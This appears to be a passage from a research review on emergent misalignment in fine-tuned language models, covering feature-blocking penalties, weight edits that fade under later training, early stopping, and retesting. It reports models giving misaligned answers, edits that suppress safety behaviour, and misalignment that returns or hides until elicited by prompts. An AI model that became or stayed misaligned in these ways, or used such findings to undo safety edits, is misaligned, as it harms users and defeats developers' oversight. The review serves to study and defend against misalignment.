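With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes, compared with 21% after one pass at λ = 1,000, though the learning-rate schedules differed slightly.

The penalty stayed close to zero throughout training, so the blocked features had not reactivated on the financial examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that these features did not cause the misalignment to return. But they computed the penalty only on the training answers, so the features could still have become more active on the unrelated questions in the misalignment test.

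The layers after layer 20, which the penalty doesn't reach, might also have learned to produce the behaviour by themselves. But freezing all of those layers did not stop the misalignment from returning. The researchers also took a model whose misalignment had come back and, for each token it wrote, replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's. This eliminated the misaligned answers, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The later layers therefore needed an altered signal from layer 20 or earlier to produce those answers.

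A new search at layer 20 found 20 more features that could induce or repair misalignment, with about 60% of the average effect of the original set. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, lowered misalignment throughout the longer training but did not end it. Most likely, the early layers learned to send a similar signal through features that were not blocked. Larger sets also tended to reduce performance on the trained task, and a strong penalty on a large set could make training unstable.

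### Weight edits that survive while their effects fade

Later training can restore a behaviour that an edit removed, even if the edited weights stay fixed. Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of two weights, which start at 1 and 0. An edit sets the first weight to 0, which removes the behaviour. If later training raises the second weight to 1, the behaviour returns in full, although the first weight is still 0.

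Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, looked for this effect in five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They wrote activation-steering directions into the weights by changing how strongly certain weight matrices add to the activations along each direction. One edit suppressed a safety behaviour and another made answers shorter. They then trained all the weights on general-purpose data that was not meant to undo the edits.

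They measured how much of an edit's effect on behaviour survived as

P = (b_original − b_tuned) / (b_original − b_edited)

where b is the rate of the safety behaviour or the average answer length. P is 1 if the whole effect survives and 0 if behaviour is back where it started. The smallest model, for example, showed the safety behaviour on 97% of test prompts at first, 8% after the edit and 63% after further training, so P = 34/89, or 0.38.

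The corresponding measure for the weights is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

where d is the steering direction and ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly the matrix W writes along it. Here 0 means that the edit is intact and 1 means that the matrix writes along d as strongly as before. The table gives averages over the five models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that score well with a model of human preferences.

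| Edit and later training | Original | After edit | After training | Effect kept (P) | Weight recovery (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour, supervised | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| Safety behaviour, RLHF | 90% | 6% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Answer length, supervised | 107.8 tokens | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 0.0004 |
| Answer length, RLHF | 107.8 tokens | 60.7 | 59.4 | 1.03 | 0.0001 |

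Supervised training removed 69% of the safety edit's effect while restoring about 1% of the original strength along the edited direction. Measured across the whole weight edit, training reversed at most 0.79% in any of the 20 runs. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along a random one, but those changes were almost at right angles to the pattern the edit had removed, so they did not restore it.

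Glass and colleagues plausibly infer that the models worked around the edit, but they did not trace how. A small weight change can have a large effect if it lines up with the inputs that a layer usually receives, so a low ρ doesn't prove that the models stopped using the steering direction. Applying the steering again after training would test whether they did.

They attribute the loss of the effect to pressure from the training data. About 0.1% of the supervised examples showed the safety behaviour that the edit had suppressed, while few directly opposed shorter answers. But they did not vary these proportions, and one model returned to its original answer length anyway. The supervised and RLHF runs also used different datasets, so the table doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better than supervised training.

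Edits to individual facts can fade even when the later training has nothing to do with them. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on other tasks, such as commonsense reasoning. In one experiment, they edited Llama 2 7B with AlphaEdit, the null-space method, then froze every edited layer and fine-tuned the others. The edits' success rate still fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 60.3% with 1,000.

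Cheng and colleagues also report that freezing the edited layers did more damage than training every layer, which left success at 98% and 90.55%. This comparison looks unreliable because both figures exactly match their results for a different model, GPT2-XL. Their main results for Llama 2 show success between 48% and 66% after training every layer, and freezing the edited layers helped a little compared with those.

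### Stopping before misalignment appears

If misalignment comes from training for too long, the simplest remedy is to stop sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by training 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They saved checkpoints throughout the roughly 40 training steps and had each checkpoint complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

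Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs than their counterparts trained on secure code. Three others did so in one run, making seven cases in all.

For each case, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint with no significant difference between the two models. By then the model had learned 93% of the insecure coding task on average. In five of the seven cases, stopping there avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. The other two kept 75% and 87%. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints at intermediate steps, so they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

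Early stopping requires no circuit, direction or labelled data, so it is an obvious baseline for more elaborate methods. But it works only if the model learns the task before becoming misaligned, which doesn't always happen. When the same 12 models were trained on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned. On average, the last safe checkpoint came after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss, and no model had a safe checkpoint at 90% or later. Some of the test sentences concerned human safety, so the trained behaviour and the spillover were harder to separate here.

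In experiments with learning-rate schedules, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment in most cases rose steadily as training loss fell. This need not contradict the results on insecure code, since loss can keep falling after a model has largely mastered the task. The finding suggests that a developer should stop training when task performance levels off, even if loss is still falling.

The definition of a safe checkpoint is also generous, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. One run of Llama 3.1 70B ended 0.99 points less aligned than its secure counterpart and counted as unaffected (p = 0.051), while a run of Qwen3-235B with a difference of 1.02 points counted as misaligned. Picking the latest checkpoint that passes makes this worse, because a harmful one can pass by chance.

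The choice of test matters just as much. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last safe checkpoint on the alignment test was step 36, when the model had learned 98.5% of the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it was step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9%. A developer who used only the alignment test would have released a less truthful model.

Stopping early can also leave the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after other remedies. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their early-stopped models system prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping had mostly hidden the problem in that model. It seems to have prevented much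 of the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the early-stopped version was usually closer to the secure one, and did better with prompts about code.

### Repeating the tests after each stage

A clean result applies only to the weights the developer tested. After any further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or editing, the developer needs to rerun the off-target tests with the same prompts and settings to see which stage caused a change. The prompts should include cues from the latest training dataset and all earlier ones.

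In experiments by Rao and colleagues, further training on harmful advice could also undo corrective training. The choice of test mattered too. StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, showed little sign of the misalignment that appeared in answers to open-ended questions.

Inspecting the weights cannot replace these tests. Glass and colleagues' edits were almost intact in models that had lost most of the intended effect. Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which a rank-1 adapter's weights were moving. It turned sharply during the first round of harmful training, but not when safe training then changed the model's behaviour.

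A company that releases a model's weights can't test what other people later do to them, but before release it can fine-tune its own copy on the sort of data users are likely to choose and repeat its tests. This trial should include longer runs than a typical user would need, because BLOCK-EM looked dependable after one pass through the data and much less so after two. It should also cover knowledge the company has tried to remove, which fine-tuning can restore even after selective gradient masking. For models a company runs itself, Glass and colleagues recommend steering the activations at run time instead of editing the weights, because the company can then recalculate the direction after each round of training.
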